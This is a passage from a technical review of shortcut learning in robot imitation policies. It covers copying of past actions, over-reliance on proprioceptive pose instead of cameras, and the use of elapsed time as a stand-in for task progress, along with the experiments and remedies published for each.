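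However, a high ratio could partly be a result of poor performance, because a robot that has fallen over or never started produces very predictable actions whatever the reason for its failure.

### Removing only the excess information

To stop the copying, Wen and colleagues train the policy against an adversary. The policy has an encoder $E$, which turns recent observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into the next action $a_t$. The adversary $D$, a third network, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

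If the encoder removed everything about the previous action, it would also lose much of what it needs for the next one, since the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore receives the true next action as well:

$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\ell\big(D(e_t,\,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adversarial term in the loss. Suppose a driver has just switched from braking to accelerating. The adversary receives the next action, accelerating, as input. If it can still predict from the features that the driver was braking, the features hold excess information, and the loss penalises the encoder. During steady driving, the adversary can predict the previous action from the next one alone, so removing the previous action from the features does not reduce the encoder's penalty. The full method also adds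 noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they carry, which discourages the encoder from keeping other unneeded details.

On Hopper, the adversary removed information about the previous action from the policy's features, beyond what the next action already provides. A newly trained network predicted the previous action with an error of 0.0050 from the next action alone and 0.0060 when it also had these features. With features from an ordinary behavior-cloned policy instead, the error was 0.0004. The new policy's error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times the ordinary policy's, but it earned a higher reward.

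The full method raised average reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 820 to 1,250 on HalfCheetah, where the expert earned 1,336. On Humanoid it raised reward only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. An adversary that did not receive the next action scored 322 on Hopper but matched the full method on the two-legged Walker2d. The mask search of de Haan and colleagues scored 145 on Hopper, probably because it could not separate the inputs into independent factors. DAgger scored 2,170 on Walker2d, well above the adversary's 1,296, but needed 1,000 expert queries. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method brought no significant gain on camera images, a serious limitation for visuomotor policies.

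### Diffusion policies and past-token prediction

Those experiments used regression, in which the network outputs one best guess at the action. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured the ratio for newer policies on three simulated arm tasks. Regression policies again had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios between roughly 0.01 and 0.1, so their movements were far less connected to their earlier movements than a demonstrator's are. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse past actions, which is the reverse of the copycat problem.

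A low ratio is also ambiguous, because jerky movements are hard to predict from earlier ones whatever causes the jerks. But a policy that samples a new action chunk every few steps needs some way to stick to the plan it has begun. If one chunk moves the arm left around an obstacle and the next moves it right, the arm may hit the obstacle.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken along with the future ones:

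$$\hat a_{t-k},\dots,\hat a_{t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k},\dots,o_t)$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps back and $h$ the number ahead. The network must extract the past actions from the frames to output them, so this method adds the kind of information that the adversary removes. To save computation, the researchers first train the image encoder on short histories, freeze it, and then train the rest of the policy on long ones. The robot can also sample several candidate sequences and follow the one whose reconstructed past actions best match those it took.

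The success rates below are percentages on six simulated tasks. "Short" means the current frame and one earlier frame, and "long" means 16 frames.

| Policy | Push-T | Square | Tool Hang | Transport | ALOHA | Long Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, short | 67 | 79 | 51 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Diffusion, long | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Diffusion, long, past-token prediction | 62 | 89 | 75 | 67 | 98 | 93 |
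| Regression, short | 64 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 43 | 0 |
| Regression, long | 31 | 78 | 40 | 51 | 100 | 89 |
| Regression, long, past-token prediction | 40 | 74 | 41 | 63 | 99 | 90 |

Longer histories lowered the diffusion policies' success on every task. Adding past-token prediction raised success above the short-history level on every task except Push-T. In four tasks on real robot arms that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, the policy with past-token prediction averaged 70% success, compared with 15% for the short-history policy.

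A longer history helped the policies in the regression rows on five of the six tasks, even though their ratios were above 1, which supposedly indicates copying past actions. A high ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a longer history does harm.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (June 2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues question whether long histories are as damaging as the diffusion rows suggest. They trained close to 200 policies on five simulated tasks, with three amounts of data for each task and histories of up to 80 frames. Success on the easy task of lifting a cube never dropped. On Square and Push-T, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when demonstrations were scarce, but the gap shrank as the researchers added data.

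The transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used largely failed even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it, while a convolutional network that attends to each past frame separately did well. Some of the collapse in the table may therefore come from the network design. Agarwal and colleagues also found no clear benefit from past-token prediction on its own. Freezing the image encoder, which Torne and colleagues had treated as a way to save computation, accounted for part of the gain. Agarwal and colleagues did only one training run per setting.

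On Square with 50 demonstrations and a more common architecture, longer histories still lowered both the validation loss and the success rate. In push-and-return, the robot pushes a block to the centre and then back to the side it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, long-history policies lacked the skill to push, but when they did manage it, they usually chose the correct side, so the failures did not look much like forgetting or ignoring the task. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting followed by drift, and they say that rigorous work has yet to establish how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. Their remedy is to vary the history length during training, which raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when data were scarce.

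Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, also find that long histories need not be catastrophic. They attribute the remaining problems to limited coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of those a robot may encounter. In one simulated task, the robot types a seven-digit password, so the policy must keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers trained a classifier to read this count from the policy's features. When they moved from expert runs to the policy's own runs, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold for policies that predicted 10 actions at a time and 2.9-fold for those that predicted 50. Predicting more actions at a time seems to discourage shortcuts, perhaps because the last action is of little use for predicting an action 50 steps ahead.

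They then trained the policy to predict the count directly. Its counting accuracy improved on expert runs but fell from 86% to 18% on its own runs, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had evidently learned a way to count that worked only when the run looked like a demonstration, possibly by using elapsed time. So a policy can misuse its history without copying its last action, and a remedy that only prevents such copying would not fix this.

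Their solution uses a vision-language model to find the frames in which something important happened, such as a button press, and keeps only those. Runs with different hesitations and missed grasps then look alike to the policy. However, someone has to specify the important events for each task, and selecting frames this way may not always be necessary. Agarwal and colleagues achieved a high success rate on a similar marshmallow-scooping task with 100 demonstrations and a plain history of 92 frames, though on a different robot.

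### Which policies copy, and why removing history is not a general cure

The evidence for copying is strongest where the policy receives its last action, or something close to it, as a few clean numbers. Lee's drone received its last command, the CARLA cars received their speed, and the simulated robots of Wen and colleagues received joint positions, which they could subtract to approximate the last action. Choosing a generative policy over regression does not prevent copying, since the drone's flow-matching policy copied too. For diffusion policies that work from camera images and predict long chunks, the evidence points more to scarce data and unsuitable architectures than to copying.

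Removing the input that a policy copies may only lead it to copy another. When Lee withheld the last command, the drone's policy copied the measured velocity instead. DAgger produced the first successes, in 21.1% of missions, but a second round and four further training recipes all did worse. The policies also kept copying the last command on expert frames.

Removing history also removes information that the task requires. In Wen and colleagues' tests, policies with two observations beat those with one on five of the six robots, even though they copied past actions. On HalfCheetah, the reward was 820 with two observations and −38 with one. A short memory can even disrupt basic movements. Agarwal and colleagues tested policies with four frames of history on a version of push-and-return where the robot grasps a brick. The policies switched back and forth between carrying the brick to the centre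 and carrying it home, because a grasped brick looks much the same on either trip. The arm jittered, causing collisions and failed grasps, and more demonstrations did not help. In another task from Sobol Mark and colleagues, the robot must put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon is invisible once it is inside, so the current frame alone does not show whether the bowl holds one lemon or two.

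## Relying on the robot's own pose instead of the cameras

Even a policy with no history usually receives proprioceptive readings. These are accurate and far more compact than an image, since seven numbers give a gripper's position, orientation and opening. Engineers include the readings because they help with precise movement, but the policy can also learn to use them as a shortcut.

Suppose every demonstration of picking up a pen takes place at a table 80 cm high, and the gripper always descends to 82 cm above the floor before closing. A policy can learn when to close from the gripper's height alone. It can learn the rest of the motion in the same way, using each gripper position, or possibly the elapsed time, to determine the next movement. At a 72 cm table, the gripper closes 8 cm too high. At a 90 cm table, the policy sends it toward a point 8 cm below the surface. A policy that copies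 its last action may never start moving, but one that replays a trajectory by pose completes the whole motion smoothly, so it looks competent until something in the workspace is moved.

### Why training favours the pose numbers

Pose can't reveal where a randomly placed pen lies, so the policy still has some reason to use the cameras. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that training neglects them anyway. In a common design, one network turns the images into visual features $f_v$ and another turns the pose into features $f_s$. A policy head takes both lists joined end to end and outputs the action. Its first layer multiplies the joined list by a matrix, which is the same as multiplying each part by its own block of the matrix and adding the results:

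$$\hat a = \big(\psi_s(f_s) + \psi_v(f_v)\big)\,W + b$$

Here $\psi_s$ and $\psi_v$ are the two blocks, and $W$ and $b$ stand for the rest of the head, as if it were linear. With a squared-error loss $L$, the chain rule gives the gradient for the visual network's parameters $\omega_v$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_v} = 2(\hat a - a)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial f_v}\cdot\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \omega_v}$$

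The factor $(\hat a - a)$ is the error of the combined prediction. Once the pose features bring this error close to zero, almost no gradient reaches the visual network, even if its features are poor.

A policy tends to learn to rely on pose more than on vision because the pose features change more. When a gripper closes, its opening goes from 1 to 0, while only a few pixels change. Suppose a pose reading $s$ equals the correct action and a visual feature carries the same information at a tenth of the scale, $v = 0.1s$, so that either one is enough to predict the action. The policy predicts $w_s s + w_v v$, with both weights starting at zero. At every step of gradient descent, $w_v$ changes by a tenth as much as $w_s$. Training ends when $w_s + 0.1w_v = 1$, which happens at $w_s \approx 0.990$ and $w_v \approx 0.099$. Pose then supplies 99% of the predicted action and vision 1%.

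This argument applies only where pose and image predict the same action. If the target's position varies across demonstrations, relying on pose leaves an error that only camera input can remove, and that error keeps training the visual network. Visual learning should therefore be slow or weak rather than absent.

Lu and colleagues expect reliance on pose to do the most harm when the robot's motion changes, for instance from carrying a part to fitting it, because the policy then has to locate something. They tested this on a simulated assembly task by letting a vision-only policy control the arm except during one window of 10 time steps, when a policy with both images and pose took over. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but success dropped noticeably when the arm was locating the base or fitting the part onto it. These may just be the hardest moments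 of the task, when switching to any weaker policy would lower the success rate.

Lu and colleagues found more direct support by testing the visual features. They froze the visual network from a policy trained with pose and trained a new head on its features alone. The resulting policy succeeded in 61% of assembly attempts, compared with 74% for one using a visual network trained with their remedy. When the objects lay outside their training positions, the success rates were 45% and 69%.

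### Slowing down the pose network

The remedy is called Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP). An algorithm first splits each demonstration into stretches in which the gripper moves, turns and opens or closes consistently. A small recurrent network then estimates the probability $\rho$ that a given moment belongs to a transition between stretches. During the first 50 of 100 passes through the data, GAP shrinks the training steps for the pose network's parameters $\omega_s$:

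$$\omega_s \leftarrow \omega_s - \lambda\,(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_{\omega_s} L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is 0.3. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the pose network takes 3% of its normal step, and when $\rho$ is 0.1 it takes 27%. The visual network always takes a full step.

Lu and colleagues report that policies given the robot's pose perform 15.8% worse than vision-only ones, but do not specify which tasks this figure covers or whether it is in percentage points. The table gives average success rates (%) for three groups of their experiments. The last row uses the generalist policy from *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024), which Lu and colleagues fine-tuned with and without pose.

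| Tasks | Vision only | Vision and pose | Vision and pose, with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks | 73 | 63 | 81 |
| Six tasks on real arms | 63 | 43 | 83 |
| Four simulated tasks, Octo | 83 | 73 | 90 |

Adding the pose input made the policies worse under ordinary training but better with GAP, so the pose readings evidently contained useful information. A simpler remedy, randomly hiding the pose input during training, averaged 73% on the eight simulated tasks and 58% on the real arms.

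It is less clear that the timing of the damping matters. The published algorithm averages $\rho$ over each training batch, and the average of 128 samples probably varies little from batch to batch. Much of the benefit may therefore come from slowing the pose network throughout training. The role of $\lambda$ is also confusing, because a smaller $\lambda$ means more damping in the formula, but Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results at $\lambda = 0.1$ to too little damping.

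### Moving the table

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, changed the pose reading itself. They fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations of a real robot putting a pen into a pen holder. The table was always 80 cm high, the holder never moved and the pen stayed within a small area. They kept the data narrow so that any success in a new layout would have to come from the policy's design. The policy's actions were displacements of the gripper from its current pose. The results table gives successes out of 30 attempts at each table height.

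| Wrist cameras | Treatment of the pose input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal | Unchanged | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| One normal | Shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One normal | Random noise of up to 5 cm in height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| One normal | Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Two wide-angle | Removed | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Shifting the reading by hand changed only the policy's information about its own height. The camera images still showed a lower or higher table, yet the policy succeeded every time. It could therefore do the task and handle the new images, so the pose reading must have caused the failures. The policy may still have relied on pose, since the shift gave it readings that were familiar from training.

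Noise helped, but less than removing the pose input. With two wide-angle wrist cameras, policies trained with noise succeeded in 63% of attempts at the two new heights, compared with 98% for policies without pose. Collecting demonstrations at every centimetre from 75 to 84 cm gave a success rate of only 12%. Both test heights lay outside that range, so the policy may have learned to handle heights within it without learning to ignore the pose reading. Adding a second task to the training data gave 0%, as did fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

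The same pattern appeared in other policies and tasks. ACT and Diffusion Policy never succeeded at the new heights with pose as an input, but they succeeded in 93% and 87% of attempts without it. When the researchers moved the pen holder sideways by 5 or 10 cm, removing pose raised π0's success rate from 0% to 58%. In shirt folding, where they moved one or both arms by 15 cm, the rate rose from 18% to 83%. For a whole-body robot fetching a bottle from a displaced refrigerator, it rose from 12% to 78%.

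None of this was visible under the training conditions. When the layout was familiar, the policies completed every attempt at the pen task and two similar tasks, with or without pose as an input. On LIBERO, average success was 93.8% with pose and 94.5% without.

### What a policy without pose needs

Policies without pose input generalized with only one of the four action representations that Zhao, Lu and colleagues compared. All four policies used the two wide-angle cameras and succeeded at the training layout. When the table height changed or the pen holder was moved, the policy that output gripper displacements still succeeded, while the other three scored zero.

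Absolute actions fail because a policy that outputs "go to 82 cm" has the height of the training table stored in its output, and removing the pose input doesn't change that. Relative joint angles fail because the same change in a joint moves the gripper differently depending on how the arm is bent. If a horizontal 50 cm link turns upwards by 0.1 radians, its tip rises about 5 cm. If the link already points up at 60 degrees, the same turn raises the tip about 2.5 cm and also moves it sideways. A policy without pose that gets the same camera view of the pen at two table heights would output the same joint change at both, and the gripper would miss at one of them. An action that specifies the gripper's displacement, such as "3 cm down", is correct at both heights.

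The cameras must also show everything the policy needs. The normal wrist camera covers 87 by 58 degrees and sometimes misses the target. The two wide-angle cameras, above and below the gripper, each cover 120 by 120 degrees. With only an overhead camera, a policy without pose input succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights and 13% with a displaced holder. Adding the two wide-angle cameras raised these rates to 98% and 58%.

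Taking the overhead camera away again raised both figures to 100%. At a table height of 100 cm, the policy failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. When the holder stood 20 cm from its usual place, the success rate was 0% with the camera and 80% without it. Wrist cameras move with the gripper, so a grasp looks much the same at any table height, whereas a fixed camera's view changes whenever the table moves. A fixed camera also shows where the arm is, so it may let the policy infer the robot's pose from the image, but the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of the unfamiliar view.

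Policies without pose also had problems. Zhao, Lu and colleagues report that moving the robot and table to a new background could require further fine-tuning. When a task needed only one of a robot's two arms, changes in the idle arm's camera view occasionally made that arm move.

### A starting pose that decides which hand to use

On a two-armed robot, the shortcut can affect the choice of hand as well as the path. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, a VLA for humanoid robots, to move an apple to a plate with a simulated Unitree G1. Their first dataset had 306 demonstrations and two starting poses. The robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and in the other when it was on the right, so the pose alone was enough to predict the side. Both poses were used when the apple was in the centre.

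Policies trained on these data averaged 5.8% success over six starting poses with only the robot's high-mounted camera, and 14.2% with wrist cameras as well. Jung and Park then collected 304 demonstrations from eight starting poses, with apples on the left and right equally often for each pose. Success rose to 63.3% and 72.5%, respectively. The datasets were almost the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. But the new dataset also covered more poses, in addition to removing the correlation between pose and side, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

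Some dependence on pose remained. From one starting pose outside the new training set, a policy with wrist cameras reached with the right hand in 7 of 8 attempts when the apple was on the left. Jung and Park replaced two of the right arm's joint angles with those from a similar pose that didn't have this effect, and the count fell to 0 of 4. The reverse exchange raised the second pose's count from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Exchanging the angles of two other joints changed almost nothing (9 of 9 for the first pose and 0 of 12 for the second), but this control is imperfect because those angles differed much less between the two poses.

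The exchange shows that the arm's configuration affected the choice of hand, but not whether the policy got this information from the joint readings or the cameras, since moving the arm changes both. Blanking the right wrist camera's image reduced wrong-hand attempts from 97% to 41%, so at least part of the cue came from images. Removing the joint readings from the input might therefore leave some of the shortcut in place. Collecting demonstrations from more starting poses addresses the shortcut whether the cue comes from the joint readings or the images. For one starting pose where a policy did badly, adding demonstrations from two nearby poses raised its success rate from 30% to 75%. The study covers one task and one robot, and the exchanges involved few attempts.

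### When pose input helps

Research teams have reported opposite effects from giving a policy the robot's pose. Ghosh and colleagues, who trained Octo on 800,000 robot episodes, report that policies with pose "seemed generally worse". They suspected causal confusion but give no figures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a benefit in *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers*. Their policy, HPT, turns images and pose into equal numbers of tokens and processes them with a transformer shared across robots. On a real sweeping task, a version trained from scratch succeeded in 43.3% of attempts with pose and 26.7% without. The researchers also compared when to introduce pose. A pretrained version succeeded in 70.0% of attempts if it received pose from pretraining onward and 63.3% if it received pose only during fine-tuning.

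Two differences between the systems could matter. HPT used a frozen, pretrained image network, so pose could suppress learning only in the layers after it, whereas Octo trained its image layers together with everything else. Octo also combined 25 datasets from different robots, and the same pose numbers may not mean the same thing on each robot. Neither team tested these explanations.

A controlled comparison suggests that pose makes little difference under familiar conditions. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of π0.5 that differed only in whether and how they received the current pose. Over 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 54.6% without pose and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the largest gain, from writing the pose into the text prompt, was clearly distinguishable from zero. That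 version gained 7 points on pick-and-place tasks but less than 1 point on knobs and switches. The pose input also included the position of the robot's base in the room, so some of the benefit may have come from that information.

Pose has a larger effect when conditions change between training and use, and whether it helps or hurts depends on what changes. If the table or the target moves relative to the robot, as in the pen experiment, the old link between pose and action no longer holds. If the camera moves, pose is the input that stays reliable. *Adapt3R* (2025) reports a test with a policy that receives a three-dimensional view of the scene, measured from the gripper. Its ACT version succeeded in about 91% of attempts under the original conditions, with or without pose. After a large change of camera position, it succeeded in 76% with pose and 45% without. In the assembly task of Lu and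 colleagues, adding pose under ordinary training lowered the success rate by 16 points when the objects were in new places, but raised it by only 1 point when the objects or the lighting changed colour.

The choice of coordinates matters too. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, trained ACT to stand up fallen bottles on shop shelves, using a robot whose arm slides along rails. They compared three ways of describing the arm's position on the rails:

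- Absolute positions for both input and actions gave 5% success at familiar positions. At new ones the robot moved so dangerously that the researchers stopped the test.
- Positions measured from where each attempt began gave 50% at familiar positions and 25% at new ones.
- No rail position as input, with actions measured from the current position, gave 20% at both.

Measuring the arm's pose relative to where it started removes the shelf's location from the pose reading but preserves how far the arm has moved. This only works if the arm starts in a similar place relative to its target. The comparison changed how actions were described as well as the input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pose reading.

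Removing pose from a trained policy is different from training one without it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, ran a cue-conflict test in which π0 had to pick up a cup with a real arm. They closed the gripper early, so its reading suggested a grasp while the cameras showed the cup still on the table. The policy continued to the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. With the pose input set to zero, it did so in 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But zeroing the input also cut success in normal use from 70% to 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that pose provides information that vision can't replace. The π0 policies that Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained without pose did no worse under familiar conditions, so part of the drop may have come from giving the network an input it wasn't trained on.

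Pose can also reveal a failed grasp, because a gripper that misses a cup closes completely instead of stopping at the cup's width. The policy in *ACiT* (2026) relies mainly on pose and uses vision for corrections. In one trial, its gripper closed on nothing, and the arm backed off and picked up the cube on the next attempt. The comparison policies kept searching in place. A policy can learn this response only if the demonstrations include missed grasps and retries. Otherwise, a closed gripper is always followed by carrying the object to its goal.

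## Using elapsed time as a measure of progress

Some tasks require a robot to keep time. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, had a real arm lower a tea infuser into a cup and lift it out about three seconds later. The scene barely changes while the tea steeps, so a single image can't show when to lift. On its own, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. With an added memory that tracks measured time, it succeeded in 15. At each observation, the memory $h$ moves from its old content towards new content $\hat h$ proposed by the network:

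$$h_n = e^{-\Delta_n/\tau_n}\,h_{n-1} + \big(1 - e^{-\Delta_n/\tau_n}\big)\,\hat h_n$$

Here $\Delta_n$ is the number of seconds since the last observation, and $\tau_n$ sets how slowly the memory changes. If $\tau_n$ is 2 seconds, 61% of the old content remains after a one-second gap and 14% after a four-second gap.

In simulation, the same kind of policy had to hold down a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. When the researchers doubled the time intervals supplied to the policy, it held the button for less time in all 50 trials. When they halved the intervals, it held the button for longer in all 50. None of these trials succeeded. The policy clearly depends on time, as this task requires.

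Such tasks usually require the time since some event, not the time since the robot was switched on. In another simulated task, the robot had to pass through an opening 6 to 9 seconds after a cue that came at a random moment. A linear readout of the policy's memory predicted the time since the cue with an average error of 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for a prediction based on the time since the episode began.

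Elapsed time becomes a shortcut when the right action depends on what has happened so far and the policy estimates that from the clock. A robot told to pick up a cube three times and then press a button should press it after the third pick, however long that takes. But if every demonstrator works at the same pace, "press after 29 seconds" fits the demonstrations about as well as "press after three picks".

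### How well the clock predicts progress

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested how well elapsed time predicts progress on two counting tasks from *RoboMME* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot memory. In PickXtimes, the robot has to pick up a cube and put it down one to five times before pressing a button. In SwingXtimes, it has to move a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times. They used only the step number to guess how many repetitions a demonstration had completed, choosing the most common count at that step in other demonstrations. The guess was right 89% of the time on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common count overall.

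Real demonstrations can be just as regular. In two datasets that people recorded by steering real robot arms, the step number predicted progress with 92% and 93% accuracy for demonstrations with three repetitions. Accuracy fell to 62% and 75% on broader data with less regular demonstrations or finer-grained stages. Fewer than 2% of the demonstrations in the two regular datasets contained a two-second pause, so training almost never penalises a policy for treating waiting as progress.

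The same assumption can enter through the training labels. Some systems label frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration with progress $t/T$, so the label rises by $H/T$ over any $H$ frames, even if the robot has undone some of its work. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (*UR-VC*, 2026) replaced each label with the average label of similar-looking frames from other episodes. In 150 real cloth-folding episodes, the corrected progress was lower about 1.7 seconds later for 13.4% of frames. They had no true progress measurements to check this against, but in the episode they illustrate, the drop coincides with a slipped grasp that wrinkles the cloth.

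### Pausing the robot

The best released RoboMME policy is π0.5 with a memory of 32 time-stamped frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far. It completed 47 of 50 PickXtimes episodes (94%) and 44 of 50 SwingXtimes episodes (88%). People succeed 100% and 80% of the time on these tasks, so the policy appears to count about as well as they do.

Zhang and An then interrupted it twice early in each episode with events that changed nothing relevant to the task. The robot either held still for five seconds, rolled its wrist back and forth for five seconds, or closed its gripper on air and returned to where it had been. In one version of each event, the frames from the interruption entered memory as usual. In the other, the robot did the same thing, but the frames stayed out of memory and the time stamps did not advance.

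| Successes out of 50 | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 47 | 44 |
| Pauses | 16 | 10 |
| Pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
| Wrist movements | 16 | 10 |
| Wrist movements, hidden from memory | 46 | 45 |
| Grasps at air | not used | 23 |
| Grasps at air, hidden from memory | not used | 47 |

When memory included the pauses, the policy stopped too early in all 34 failures on PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 on SwingXtimes. No episode that required two or more repetitions succeeded on either task. All 16 PickXtimes episodes that required only one repetition succeeded, because the first natural moment to press the button was the right one.

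A pause could lower success without affecting memory, for example by interrupting a movement or leaving the arm in an unusual position. The hidden condition rules this out as the main explanation, because it kept the same physical interruption and changed only the contents of memory, and success returned to about its normal level. It doesn't show whether the frames or the time stamps cause the drop in success, because hiding a pause changes both.

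When Zhang and An trained their own copy of the policy, hiding the pauses on SwingXtimes restored success only to 38, compared with 48 without pauses. They tested one explanation, that hiding the pauses also removes the arm's last bit of motion as it settles, but it failed, so the gap remains unexplained.

Even fairly short pauses can lower success. Two half-second pauses had little effect, but two 1.5-second pauses cut success to 24 and 21. Random short stops, about seven per episode and eight seconds in total, cut it to 20 and 17. These stops are closer to what a slow planner or a safety system might cause on a real robot.

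### Changing the speed of the clock

If the policy uses the time stamps to judge progress, changing them should change when it stops, even with no pause. Zhang and An multiplied every time stamp in memory by a constant and left the frames unchanged. On PickXtimes, the policy normally presses the button at about 14 seconds when the task calls for one repetition, 21 seconds for two and 29 seconds for three. When the time stamps are multiplied by 1.5, the time after two repetitions becomes about 32 seconds, already past the usual time for three, so a robot asked for three should stop early. When they are halved, the time after three repetitions becomes less than 15 seconds, so the robot should continue.

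Both predictions held. The fast clock cut success from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. The slow clock cut it to 24, with 23 failures from extra repetitions and 3 from early presses. Unfamiliar time stamps can't explain the slow-clock result, because the halved values stay within the range seen in training. On SwingXtimes, the slow clock cut success from 44 to 20, but the fast clock only lowered it to 37, a drop that could be due to chance.

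Elapsed time also fits the results with pauses. With a ten-second wait, 31 seconds have elapsed by the end of the second repetition, so a robot told to do three repetitions stops after two. That result alone would also fit a policy that counts the interruption as an extra repetition. Pauses of 15 seconds distinguish the two explanations. They bring the elapsed time to 44 seconds by the end of the first repetition, so a policy that follows the clock should stop there even if the task calls for four or five. In new episodes that required at least three repetitions, all 29 early presses by the retrained policy came after exactly one.

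### Removing the time stamps

Training without time stamps is only a partial remedy. When Zhang and An tried it, changing the clock speed no longer affected the policy, but pauses still did. The new policy completed 42 PickXtimes episodes and 47 SwingXtimes episodes without pauses. Two five-second pauses cut these counts to 21 and 14, and hiding the pauses brought them back up to 44 and 46.

The pauses still take up space in memory. If the robot has worked for 450 steps and paused for 200, the pauses make up 31% of the timeline, so about 10 of the 32 evenly spaced frames show nothing happening.

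Several controls tested whether these frames cause the drop in success. Replacing each one with the last frame before the first pause made little difference, with 17 successes on PickXtimes, so their content isn't important. The loss of working frames doesn't explain the drop either, since there were 38 successes when the researchers kept only the working frames that survive a pause and repeated each in place to fill the memory. They then inserted blocks of identical frames without any pause. Two such frames did no harm (45 successes), six did little (37), and twelve did almost as much as real pauses (24). Zhang and An do not determine which feature of these blocks the policy uses.

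### Other kinds of memory

If the trouble comes from filling memory by time, memories filled in other ways should fail differently. Zhang and An ran the same kinds of interruption on other released policies, with these results on PickXtimes:

| What the memory stores | No interruption | Pauses | Wrist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced frames | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| Image regions that changed | 39 | 30 | 21 |
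| Key frames chosen through sub-goals | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Written sub-goals | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| One motion token per step (LTM-π) | 50 | 7 | 15 |
| Two frames per second (SimpleMemVLA) | 50 | 47 | 38 |

Pauses lasted 15 seconds in the first four rows and 5 seconds in the last two. A memory of changed image regions records little during a pause but a lot when the wrist moves, which fits its results. Memories that advance only when the robot reaches a sub-goal were unaffected, though the written version almost never succeeded on SwingXtimes even without interruptions. SimpleMemVLA stores frames at a fixed rate, so pauses should have hurt it as they did LTM-π. They hardly did on this task, but they reduced its successes on SwingXtimes by 12.

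### Training with pauses, or remembering events

One way to break the link between time and progress is to add pauses to the training data. Zhang and An inserted one to three pauses of 1 to 30 seconds into the memory for 80% of training samples, and later tried fewer, shorter pauses. The other way is to change what enters memory. Their event index detects stretches in which the robot returns to an earlier configuration, the rest of the scene is unchanged, and nothing has made or lost contact. It reduces each such stretch, and any long period without movement, to very few frames and renumbers the time stamps. The event index works on an already trained policy.

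| Policy | No pauses (Pick / Swing) | Pauses (Pick / Swing) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | 41 / 48 | 17 / 10 |
| Same policy with event index | 36 / 48 | 34 / 30 |
| Retrained on a second machine | 32 / 46 | 16 / 11 |
| Second machine, many added pauses | 24 / 19 | 25 / 10 |
| Second machine, fewer added pauses | 39 / 48 | 19 / 12 |

On PickXtimes, pauses did not reduce the success of the policy trained with many added pauses, but only because that training had made it bad at counting. On new episodes without pauses, it succeeded 17 and 20 times, compared with 45 and 44 for the policy trained without added pauses. Training with milder pauses preserved more of the counting ability but did not protect the policy against pauses. The policy trained without time stamps shows that a network can learn to count without a clock, so the augmented policy may have failed because idle frames filled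 its memory.

The event index did much better, and it also raised success under grasps at air from 13 to 43 on SwingXtimes. Its rule resembles the key-frame selection of Sobol Mark and colleagues, except that nobody has to list the important events for each task. However, the rule closely matches the way Zhang and An built their interruptions, and it relies on the simulator for the robot's outline and contact forces. It can also discard real progress, since a robot that puts down a cube and reaches for it again has returned to an earlier state. Over 150 uninterrupted PickXtimes runs, the index lowered the released policy's successes from 139 to 120, partly because the robot did extra repetitions. Under random short stops, it added only 7 successes on each task, which could be chance.

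An event index is wrong for tasks that depend on duration. In one such task, the robot must move an object while a timer light is in a target window. A policy succeeded in 35 of 50 episodes when its memory included a pause, and in none when the pause was hidden.

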